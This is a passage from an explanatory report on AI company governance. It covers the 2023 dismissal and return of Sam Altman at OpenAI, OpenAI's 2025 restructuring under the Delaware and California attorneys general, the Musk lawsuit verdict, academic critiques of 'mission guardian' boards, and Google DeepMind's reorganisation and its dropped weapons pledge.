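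Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2.30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad." When he asked to join the directors' meeting, she said they did not want him there. He wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". Murati answered that the board was convinced he had to leave and had explained to her why he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why the directors had said all weekend that they wanted him back. Murati hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

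Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team, and Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee. On Monday 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Field put the eventual number of signatories at more than 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

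The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. In messages that OpenAI published a week later, Altman confirmed a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, was chair, and the other members were D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat immediately, and the new directors promised an independent review of the events. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee" or "a single customer".

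### Why a board with full legal authority lost

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make employees stay. If 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have owned valuable software, but few people would have remained to improve it. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for money and processors. Both the employees and Microsoft wanted Altman back, and they could put pressure on the directors without having a vote on the board.

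A threat of mass resignation is usually hard to believe, because each person must find a new job and cannot be sure that colleagues will follow. Nadella reduced both problems by offering everyone a job with the same colleagues, under the leaders they wanted. The offer only had to be believable enough for the staff to use it against the board, so Microsoft never had to show that it would hire 700 people or say what it would pay them for the shares they would leave behind.

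Staff also had money at stake. In September 2023 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares, so many employees could expect a large payout soon. A divided company without its best-known leader would have struggled to complete the sale at that price. Aprill and colleagues thought the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit from the sale.

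A simple example shows how the shares and the expected behaviour of colleagues worked together. Suppose an engineer could sell her shares for $2 million in the coming sale but would get nothing if OpenAI broke up. If she signs the letter and the board stays in charge of a working company, she expects damage to her career equivalent to losing $100,000.

She first expects only 50 colleagues to sign. OpenAI can carry on without them, so her shares are safe whether or not the board stays. She puts the chance that it stays at 95%, which gives signing an expected cost of 0.95 × $100,000, or $95,000. Signing would bring her almost nothing in return, so she does not sign.

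Then she hears that 700 colleagues will sign. If the board refuses to give way, there will be no working company left in which it could punish her, so signing now carries almost no risk. Her colleagues' departure would also make her shares worthless. If her signature raises the chance of the board giving way by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth 0.001 × $2 million, or $2,000, to her, so she signs.

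She had the same shares and the same opinion of Altman in both cases, but decided differently because she expected everyone else to act differently. During the real crisis, staff could easily predict what their colleagues would do, since hundreds of them were posting hearts online in support of Altman. Even an engineer without any shares might have signed to avoid staying behind in an empty office. The number of signatures therefore shows that almost nobody expected the board to win, but it is poor evidence of how many employees admired Altman, how many wanted to protect their money, and how many expected the rest to go.

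The directors made this outcome more likely by failing to explain themselves. Staff had to weigh a single sentence about candour against the warnings of executives they knew. The most detailed evidence came from Murati and Sutskever, so the directors could hardly have published it without revealing their sources. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision. According to Toner, Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and did not realize that her own support would have done that.

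Both insiders who had supplied the case against Altman then signed the letter demanding his return. After that, even employees who doubted Altman had little reason to side with the board.

### What the review and the trial settled

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

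WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted too quickly, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. The firm concluded that they had the legal right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

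These findings did not fully clear Altman, although he rejoined the board the same day. WilmerHale judged that the November announcement had accurately described the directors' reasons, which means they did believe Altman had not been candid. The published summary did not cover whether they were right or what had caused the loss of trust. Boards also often dismiss chief executives whose conduct does not "mandate" removal. Taylor said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

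The review's independence was limited, because both members of the committee had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. If they had found that he had lied, they would have reopened the crisis they had joined to end. WilmerHale's criticism of the process is easier to trust, because Sutskever, who had wanted the dismissal, later agreed under oath that his fellow directors had rushed it. He blamed their inexperience "in board matters".

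At the trial in May 2026, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He also said he had not known about some of the specific accusations, which is plausible because the directors had deliberately kept the memo from him.

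AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether what the former directors had said about Altman was true.

### What the dispute was about

Many early reports presented the dismissal as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it, and some evidence supports this. Toner's paper had criticised the rush that ChatGPT's release set off among competitors, and newspapers reported that some directors wanted to balance growth with safety. Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Fried and Reiter still think worries about hasty and opaque commercialisation were probably part of the motive.

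The participants mostly denied that Altman was dismissed over the speed of OpenAI's work. Toner wrote in November 2023 that the board had not acted out of a desire to slow the company down. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion, although the new board had reasons to welcome it.

The evidence for a dispute over honesty is stronger. The directors gave this reason the day they dismissed Altman, before there was any lawsuit, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave much the same reason under oath more than two years later. Murati testified that Altman had said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had complained in writing about his management in 2022, so she did not invent her frustration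 for the trial.

The four witnesses' accounts partly depend on one another, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the independent directors relied partly on both. The claim about ChatGPT's launch is stronger evidence because Toner was describing what the board itself had or had not heard. It shows a failure to inform the directors, but it is harder to prove that Altman meant to deceive them.

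Safety and honesty were also connected, because outside directors could not inspect every model and relied on Altman to tell them whether OpenAI had followed its safety procedures. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance who testified for Musk, said that a board could not accept a false statement that a model needed no safety review, even if the model later turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him at least $300,000, and he was assuming that its version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode was true. Even so, directors who reasoned as he did could dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty and sincerely believe that they were protecting the safety mission, without wanting to slow anything down.

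The board's mistakes are better documented than Altman's. Its members did not verify the memo, prepare staff and investors, secure Murati's public support or offer a persuasive example of what Altman had done. Toner's remark about destroying the company was defensible under the nonprofit's charter, but it gave people with jobs and shares there reason to think she might sacrifice both. Secrecy explains some of these failures, since a longer inquiry might have given Altman time to organise against the directors, but not why they had no fuller statement ready once he knew.

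Better preparation would have improved the board's chances of success without guaranteeing it. Aprill and colleagues suspected that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board". The letter and Microsoft's offer are strong evidence for this view. But staff were powerful only because nearly all of them acted together, and the directors' silence made that much easier. If Murati had publicly defended the decision and described her own experience, some of her colleagues might have hesitated. The directors would still have faced an angry supplier and employees who wanted their share sale to go ahead.

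The crisis exposed a limit on the board's legal control that had not been apparent under the 2019 structure. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss a chief executive without anyone's permission, but the dismissal would last only if enough employees accepted a successor and Microsoft kept supplying the company. Nearly all the employees supported Altman, as did Microsoft.

### Who left afterwards

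Toner and McCauley left the board as part of the settlement, and Sutskever lost his seat. Of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo stayed. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors were added: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked comparable safety experience.

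Altman's statement that OpenAI had lost no employees was soon out of date. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati in September, and each founded a competing company. Fried and Reiter cite these exits as one reason to think the directors had defeated their own purpose. The crisis is more clearly linked to the exit of Sutskever, who stopped working at the company afterward, than to that of Murati, who stayed in her old job for another ten months. In 2026 Sutskever put the value of his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

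Jakub Pachocki, one of three researchers who had quit during the crisis and rejoined when Altman returned, replaced Sutskever as chief scientist.

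## 2024–2026: OpenAI changes its legal structure

After Altman's return, OpenAI kept the unusual structure it had used since 2019, in which a nonprofit board controlled the business and investors could earn only a set multiple of their money. By late 2024, its leaders wanted to end both the nonprofit's control and the cap on returns. They removed the cap, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California made them keep the nonprofit in control.

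### The case against the profit cap

Investors in young technology companies expect to lose money on most of them and make it back on a rare large success, but a cap limits how much that success can return. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that a lab will return 30 times her money and a 90% chance that it will return nothing. On average, she would triple her investment. If a cap limits her to six times her money, the multiple Microsoft accepted in 2021, the average falls to 0.6 times her investment, and she would do better to keep her cash.

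The cap mattered less to investors who bought in late, when OpenAI's valuation was already high and a sixfold gain had become less likely. But OpenAI had agreed different caps on different investments, so investors' stakes were not interchangeable in the way that shares on a stock exchange need to be. In December 2024 the company said it wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Fried and Reiter found that the Japanese investment group SoftBank had also put direct pressure on OpenAI by making new funding conditional on a for-profit corporation without a cap.

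OpenAI's first plan would have removed the profit cap and ended the nonprofit's control. The operating company would have become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a "significant" shareholder. The nonprofit's directors would have lost the power to dismiss the chief executive, which they had used in 2023.

Campaigners such as Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, and Musk was already suing OpenAI over its for-profit business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California had the most power to stop it. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds charitable assets in California, so both states supervise it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".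 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan emerged, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It told employees it had done so after talks with "civic leaders" and the two attorneys general.

### What the attorneys general required

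In late October 2025, Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, conditionally agreed not to object to the revised plan. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out most of the conditions. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure of October 2025 |
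|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's role | Controls the company | Shareholder without control | Appoints every director and owns 26% |
| Directors' duty | The mission comes first | Balance mission, profit and people affected | Mission only on safety and security, a balance on everything else |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company, OpenAI Group, through special Class N shares. While it holds these shares, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also veto a change to the company's mission, a sale of the company or its main assets, and the creation of almost any new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

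Other shareholders can remove directors, but with difficulty. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation may dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months, which is two directors on a board of seven. If each share carries one vote, two-thirds of the 74% held outside the Foundation is about 49% of the company. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% in October 2025, so they would have needed Microsoft's support. The Foundation could then choose the replacements, which is why Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite".

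The directors have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's board on most questions, but the memorandum requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security. The charter protects them from liability for following this rule. Anthropic's directors have no equivalent rule and may weigh profit in every decision.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The memorandum defines that right by the committee's practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI has not fully described that practice. The contract goes to the attorney general, not the public.

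The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, although he can attend its meetings and see its papers. When the new structure took effect, the Foundation's seven other directors all sat on both boards, so every other member of his committee was also a director of the company whose releases the committee could block. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the company's compliance chief.

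California also secured continuing oversight. The Foundation must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such changes, and senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

### What the Foundation and Microsoft gained and gave up

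The restructuring replaced the nonprofit's claim on everything above the caps with an ordinary 26% stake in the company. As a simplified example, suppose the old caps totalled exactly $250 billion, roughly the figure OpenAI's representative gave in Musk's lawsuit, and the nonprofit would have received all the money above them. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $78 billion from its stake, compared with $50 billion under the old rule. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, it would get $260 billion instead of $750 billion. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either rule at a total payout of about $338 billion.

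The Foundation therefore gains if OpenAI does moderately well, and gives up the most if AGI makes a few investors enormously rich, which is the case the founders designed the cap for. Other terms complicate this comparison. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, while later share sales could dilute its 26%. Microsoft's largest cap was due to grow by 20% a year, so the old rule would have become less generous to the nonprofit over time. Bonta made his consent conditional on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit.

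Microsoft's 27% stake did not give it the right to appoint a director. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. That is about 19 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so Microsoft had influence as a supplier even without a board seat.

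### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the new structure. He sued in 2024, dropped the case in June and filed a similar one in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust (a legal duty to use donations for the donor's intended purpose) and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted the court to transfer up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

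Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had moved its staff and technology into the for-profit company until the nonprofit was a "shell". They said the company had abandoned its commitments to safety and to publishing its technology openly after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company, and that the $38 million he gave came with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They also noted that he had founded a competitor, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued.

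The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The time limit for suing was three years, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk filed his suit in August 2024, so the limit reached back to August 2021. By then OpenAI had created the capped-profit company, taken Microsoft's first investment and given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, all publicly. Musk therefore had to persuade the jury that the breach came later, with the 2023 investment, or that he could not have known of it sooner.

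The jurors decided only whether the lawsuit was filed in time, according to The Decoder (2026), and did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to donors. The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's conversion was proper, although the company's lawyers welcomed it as vindication. It means that a donor who objects to a change at a charity has to sue early, perhaps before the change has done much visible harm.

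Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when someone knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. By early December 2026, there was no reliable public report of a filing or a ruling.

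### Can mission guardians do too much?

Two weeks before the verdict, Fried and Reiter published a criticism of OpenAI's new structure. They accept the usual worry that the guardians of a mission will give in to pressure for profit, but argue that the features meant to protect guardians from this pressure create the opposite danger.

Nobody can replace fully protected guardians, who choose their own successors, whereas investors can replace an ordinary director who destroys a company's value. Pay cannot guide these guardians either, because no one can measure how much a decision "benefits humanity". Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". They may pursue their own idea of the mission at great cost to investors, and may do it so badly that the mission suffers too. Fried and Reiter call this double failure "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company where they think it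 first occurred.

The consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To reassure people who feared for the brand's progressive politics, it accepted a board of 11 on which nine independent directors chose their own successors. These directors were mainly responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, for example, the directors objected to closing a factory in Vermont, and by their account Unilever kept it open.

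In July 2020 the directors told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank and other territory Israel has controlled since 1967. A year later the company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Israeli law did not let him refuse to sell in some of these places while selling in others. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added to the announcement a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors publicly disowned it.

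At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger, the licensee, sued. Although the directors had wanted the sales to end, Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by permanently giving him the rights to the business in Israel and the territories, except for the English-language trademarks.

The directors sued Unilever twice. Unilever eventually moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which listed its shares in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. They and Mittal have challenged the new rules in court.

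Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to fire Altman. The directors put the whole company at risk, apparently in part because they thought he could not be trusted on safety. He stayed, most of them left, and Sutskever and Murati later founded competitors. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the danger, because the directors still choose their own successors and may still put the mission above profit.

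Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis soon. OpenAI's current directors probably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently than their predecessors. Rivals have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would achieve less, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But Ben & Jerry's directors also seemed harmless in 2000, and Fried and Reiter think the risk will grow as new directors replace the current ones.

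Fried and Reiter therefore favour a removal clause like Anthropic's, because they expect guardians who know shareholders can remove them to avoid extreme decisions. They admit that the clause also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also warn governments not to rely on companies to appoint guardians voluntarily, since competitors without guardians would take up whatever a lab with guardians gave up.

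### How far three cases can support the argument

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians have a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities depend on the companies' profits. Two of the three companies have had crises, which is striking but weak statistical evidence. Even if only one in five such arrangements ever failed, at least two out of three would fail about 10% of the time.

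The Ben & Jerry's boycott clearly did Unilever some harm, but nobody has separated its cost from that of the company's other problems. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Their source for the chief executive's retirement a year later links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

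The directors may not have defeated their own purpose, either. Fried and Reiter concede that "taking a stand" may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. In a 2022 settlement, the directors also won $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, although both sides later fought over how Unilever carried out the settlement. Unilever could hand the business to Zinger only because the guardians' power was limited, so the case could support giving guardians more power as well as less.

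No one knows what would have happened at OpenAI if the directors had not dismissed Altman. Sutskever had wanted him out for at least a year and might have resigned anyway. Murati had complained about his management since 2022 and stayed for ten months after the crisis. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and they acknowledge that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety. The same directors, under the same rules, might have succeeded if they had prepared the dismissal better. If so, the way they used their power was part of the problem, along with the fact that they had it.

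OpenAI's experience also weakens the case for a removal clause, because employees and Microsoft forced the guardians out within five days without one. Fried and Reiter could reply that a clause would have made the directors more cautious and spared the company a near-collapse. That is plausible, but no one has yet used Anthropic's clause. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that others might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. His paper with Reiter discloses that he has also worked as a paid or unpaid expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but it doesn't say which.

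### The criticism that the structure binds too little

Other critics think OpenAI's nonprofit will hardly act at all. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Its board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed, which supports Weissman's doubt about the nonprofit's control.

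The overlap between the boards is the strongest evidence for this view. A Foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would usually be overruling a decision they had helped make. In a published explanation quoted by Fried and Reiter, OpenAI says the overlap lets the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". This is the closest OpenAI has come to answering Weissman, and it partly concedes his point, because directors can act as a check on a company only if they can disagree with the people who run it.

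Jennings would answer that the conditions give safety "primacy" and that her office and California's can enforce them. The two offices have that power and used it to make OpenAI abandon its first plan. But state attorneys general have small staffs and many charities to supervise, and almost nobody else could sue on the public's behalf. The conditions could also change. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

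The safety committee's veto could prove Weissman wrong more clearly than any other part of the new structure. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, but not to publish the committee's decisions. The committee could therefore block a release, or approve one despite serious doubts, without the public knowing.

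## 2023–2026: Google and Meta reorganise their AI research

Google and Meta can reorganise their AI labs without the kind of consent that OpenAI's leaders had to negotiate with two attorneys general before restructuring their company. The labs are divisions of large, profitable companies and have no body charged with protecting a mission. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority in Meta. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis remained chief executive of Google's lab while its direction changed, whereas Meta put a newcomer in charge of its lab.

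### Google merges its two labs

On 20 April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based in California. Google researchers, several of them from Brain, had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google had declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a similar reason, saying that a single team with Google's computing resources would speed up progress. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) also promised safer and more responsible development.

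Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, became its chief scientist but reported to Pichai. According to The Next Web, their first joint project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of material, such as text and images. These became Gemini, Google's main family of models.

Two years after failing to win independence for DeepMind, Hassabis led Google's main AI research, but he also had to supply AI for Google's products. The lab had no other large customer. British company filings show that DeepMind's more than $7.8 billion in revenue in the five years to 2024 came from other parts of Alphabet. In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind (Google, *The AI opportunity*). In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer said that people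 who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

### Fewer papers and more work on Gemini

Google published the transformer in 2017 for anyone to use, but by April 2025 DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to seven current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised their accounts from the Financial Times. Strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. Scientists also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques.

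DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it remained committed to publishing research. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traced the change to the 2023 merger and reported that teams working on Gemini had more access to resources than research teams. If so, DeepMind was partly depriving its other research of resources, although nobody has published the allocations that would show by how much. Most of this evidence comes from a single Financial Times investigation.

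Google also became slower to publish safety information. It released a detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro months after the model itself, according to Fortune (2025), and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust.

The AlphaFold team is the clearest case of a research team losing its separate existence. Its software predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team. DeepMind confirmed the staff moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some researchers moved to Gemini projects, some to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, and some to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

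DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team, possibly as much because the project had succeeded as because of commercial pressure. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, called the decision "not surprising" because the lab had chosen a problem with a clear test and passed it. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same. AlphaFold's database and prediction server remain available, and outside groups have built their own versions.

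However, Moult also named related problems that nobody has fully solved, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work. DeepMind could have kept the team to work on those. The magazine noted that AlphaFold had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and that Hassabis's decision to give it away had reportedly caused friction. Both explanations are plausible, but neither means that DeepMind has given up science. In September 2026, according to Fortune, it published predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome.

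Many researchers left altogether. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan gives 2025 hiring-to-departure ratios of 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. DeepMind made almost half of all such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth by 2025–26.

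Zeki linked the decline to the publication rules, but the timing is weak evidence because rivals were also offering huge pay packages and shares that might soon be listed. Zeki's data also show less damage to language-model research than it suggested. It reported a net loss of expertise because 19.2% of leavers specialised in language and multimodal models, against 15.6% of joiners. But if two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind would have lost about 19 such specialists in 100 departures and gained about 31 in 200 arrivals. DeepMind probably gained specialists overall, though the figures do not show whether the newcomers were as good as people like Jumper, who joined Anthropic in June 2026.

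### Google drops its weapons pledge

In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025.

The new principles replaced these prohibitions with a judgement about risks and benefits. According to Quartz, Google now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and the senior vice-president James Manyika said the company would assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". They said Google had revised the principles because AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published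 their own frameworks, and democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

Google's post did not say that the company was dropping its promises on weapons and surveillance. In a letter, Senator Markey's office complained that the post's closest reference to the change was a vague commitment to develop AI responsibly. Google's reasons could justify some military work, but they do not explain why it also needed to drop the limit on surveillance or why it did not tell readers.

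In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June and named the deal as the trigger. A group of London staff had begun campaigning for a union in May, and Nolan traced their campaign to the 2025 change in the principles. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a British conciliation service.

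The old pledge might not have prevented the Pentagon deal. It covered technologies whose main purpose was to cause injury, and Google could have argued that this excluded a general-purpose model like Gemini. But employees would have had a specific promise to cite, and Google would have had to explain why the contract did not break it.

Hassabis had sought a binding ban on weapons and surveillance in the failed talks over DeepMind's independence, but in 2025 he co-signed the post that replaced Google's voluntary pledge. He may have changed his mind about the risks, or concluded that he could do more good by staying. In either case, his leadership of DeepMind did not preserve the pledge, because Google's management could withdraw it without consent from him or any outside body.

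### Hassabis steps aside

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Dean left the same day to start a public benefit corporation with three Google colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, his technical co-lead on Gemini. Google is to invest in the new company. A spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

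In notes to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on science and the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*).

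Other accounts put more weight on Google's commercial position. Gemini 3 briefly led the field in November 2025, but by August 2026 the next flagship model was months late and behind its rivals at coding. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that Brin told hundreds of employees in April that DeepMind had to move faster. Brin has no executive title but used his standing as co-founder to push resources towards particular work, especially self-improving AI. One of Cai's sources said Brin backed Kavukcuoglu.

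Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its research autonomy. However, two of Cai's sources said that at a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

These accounts can be reconciled, because Hassabis could be happy to give up a job that Google's owners also wanted someone else to do. The Information argued that the announcement meant little, because Kavukcuoglu already ran DeepMind day to day. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had overseen the development of Google's models for more than a year, and in 2025 Pichai had also made him Google's chief AI architect and moved him to California.

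DeepMind's turn towards products therefore began well before Hassabis left his post. Although two of Cai's sources said that he had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, he still had the authority of a chief executive when DeepMind restricted its publications and when Google revised its principles. He also publicly supported much of the new direction, and in his August note he praised DeepMind for becoming "the AI engine room of Google". The demand for a competitive model and the shortage of processors explain more of the change than his departure does.

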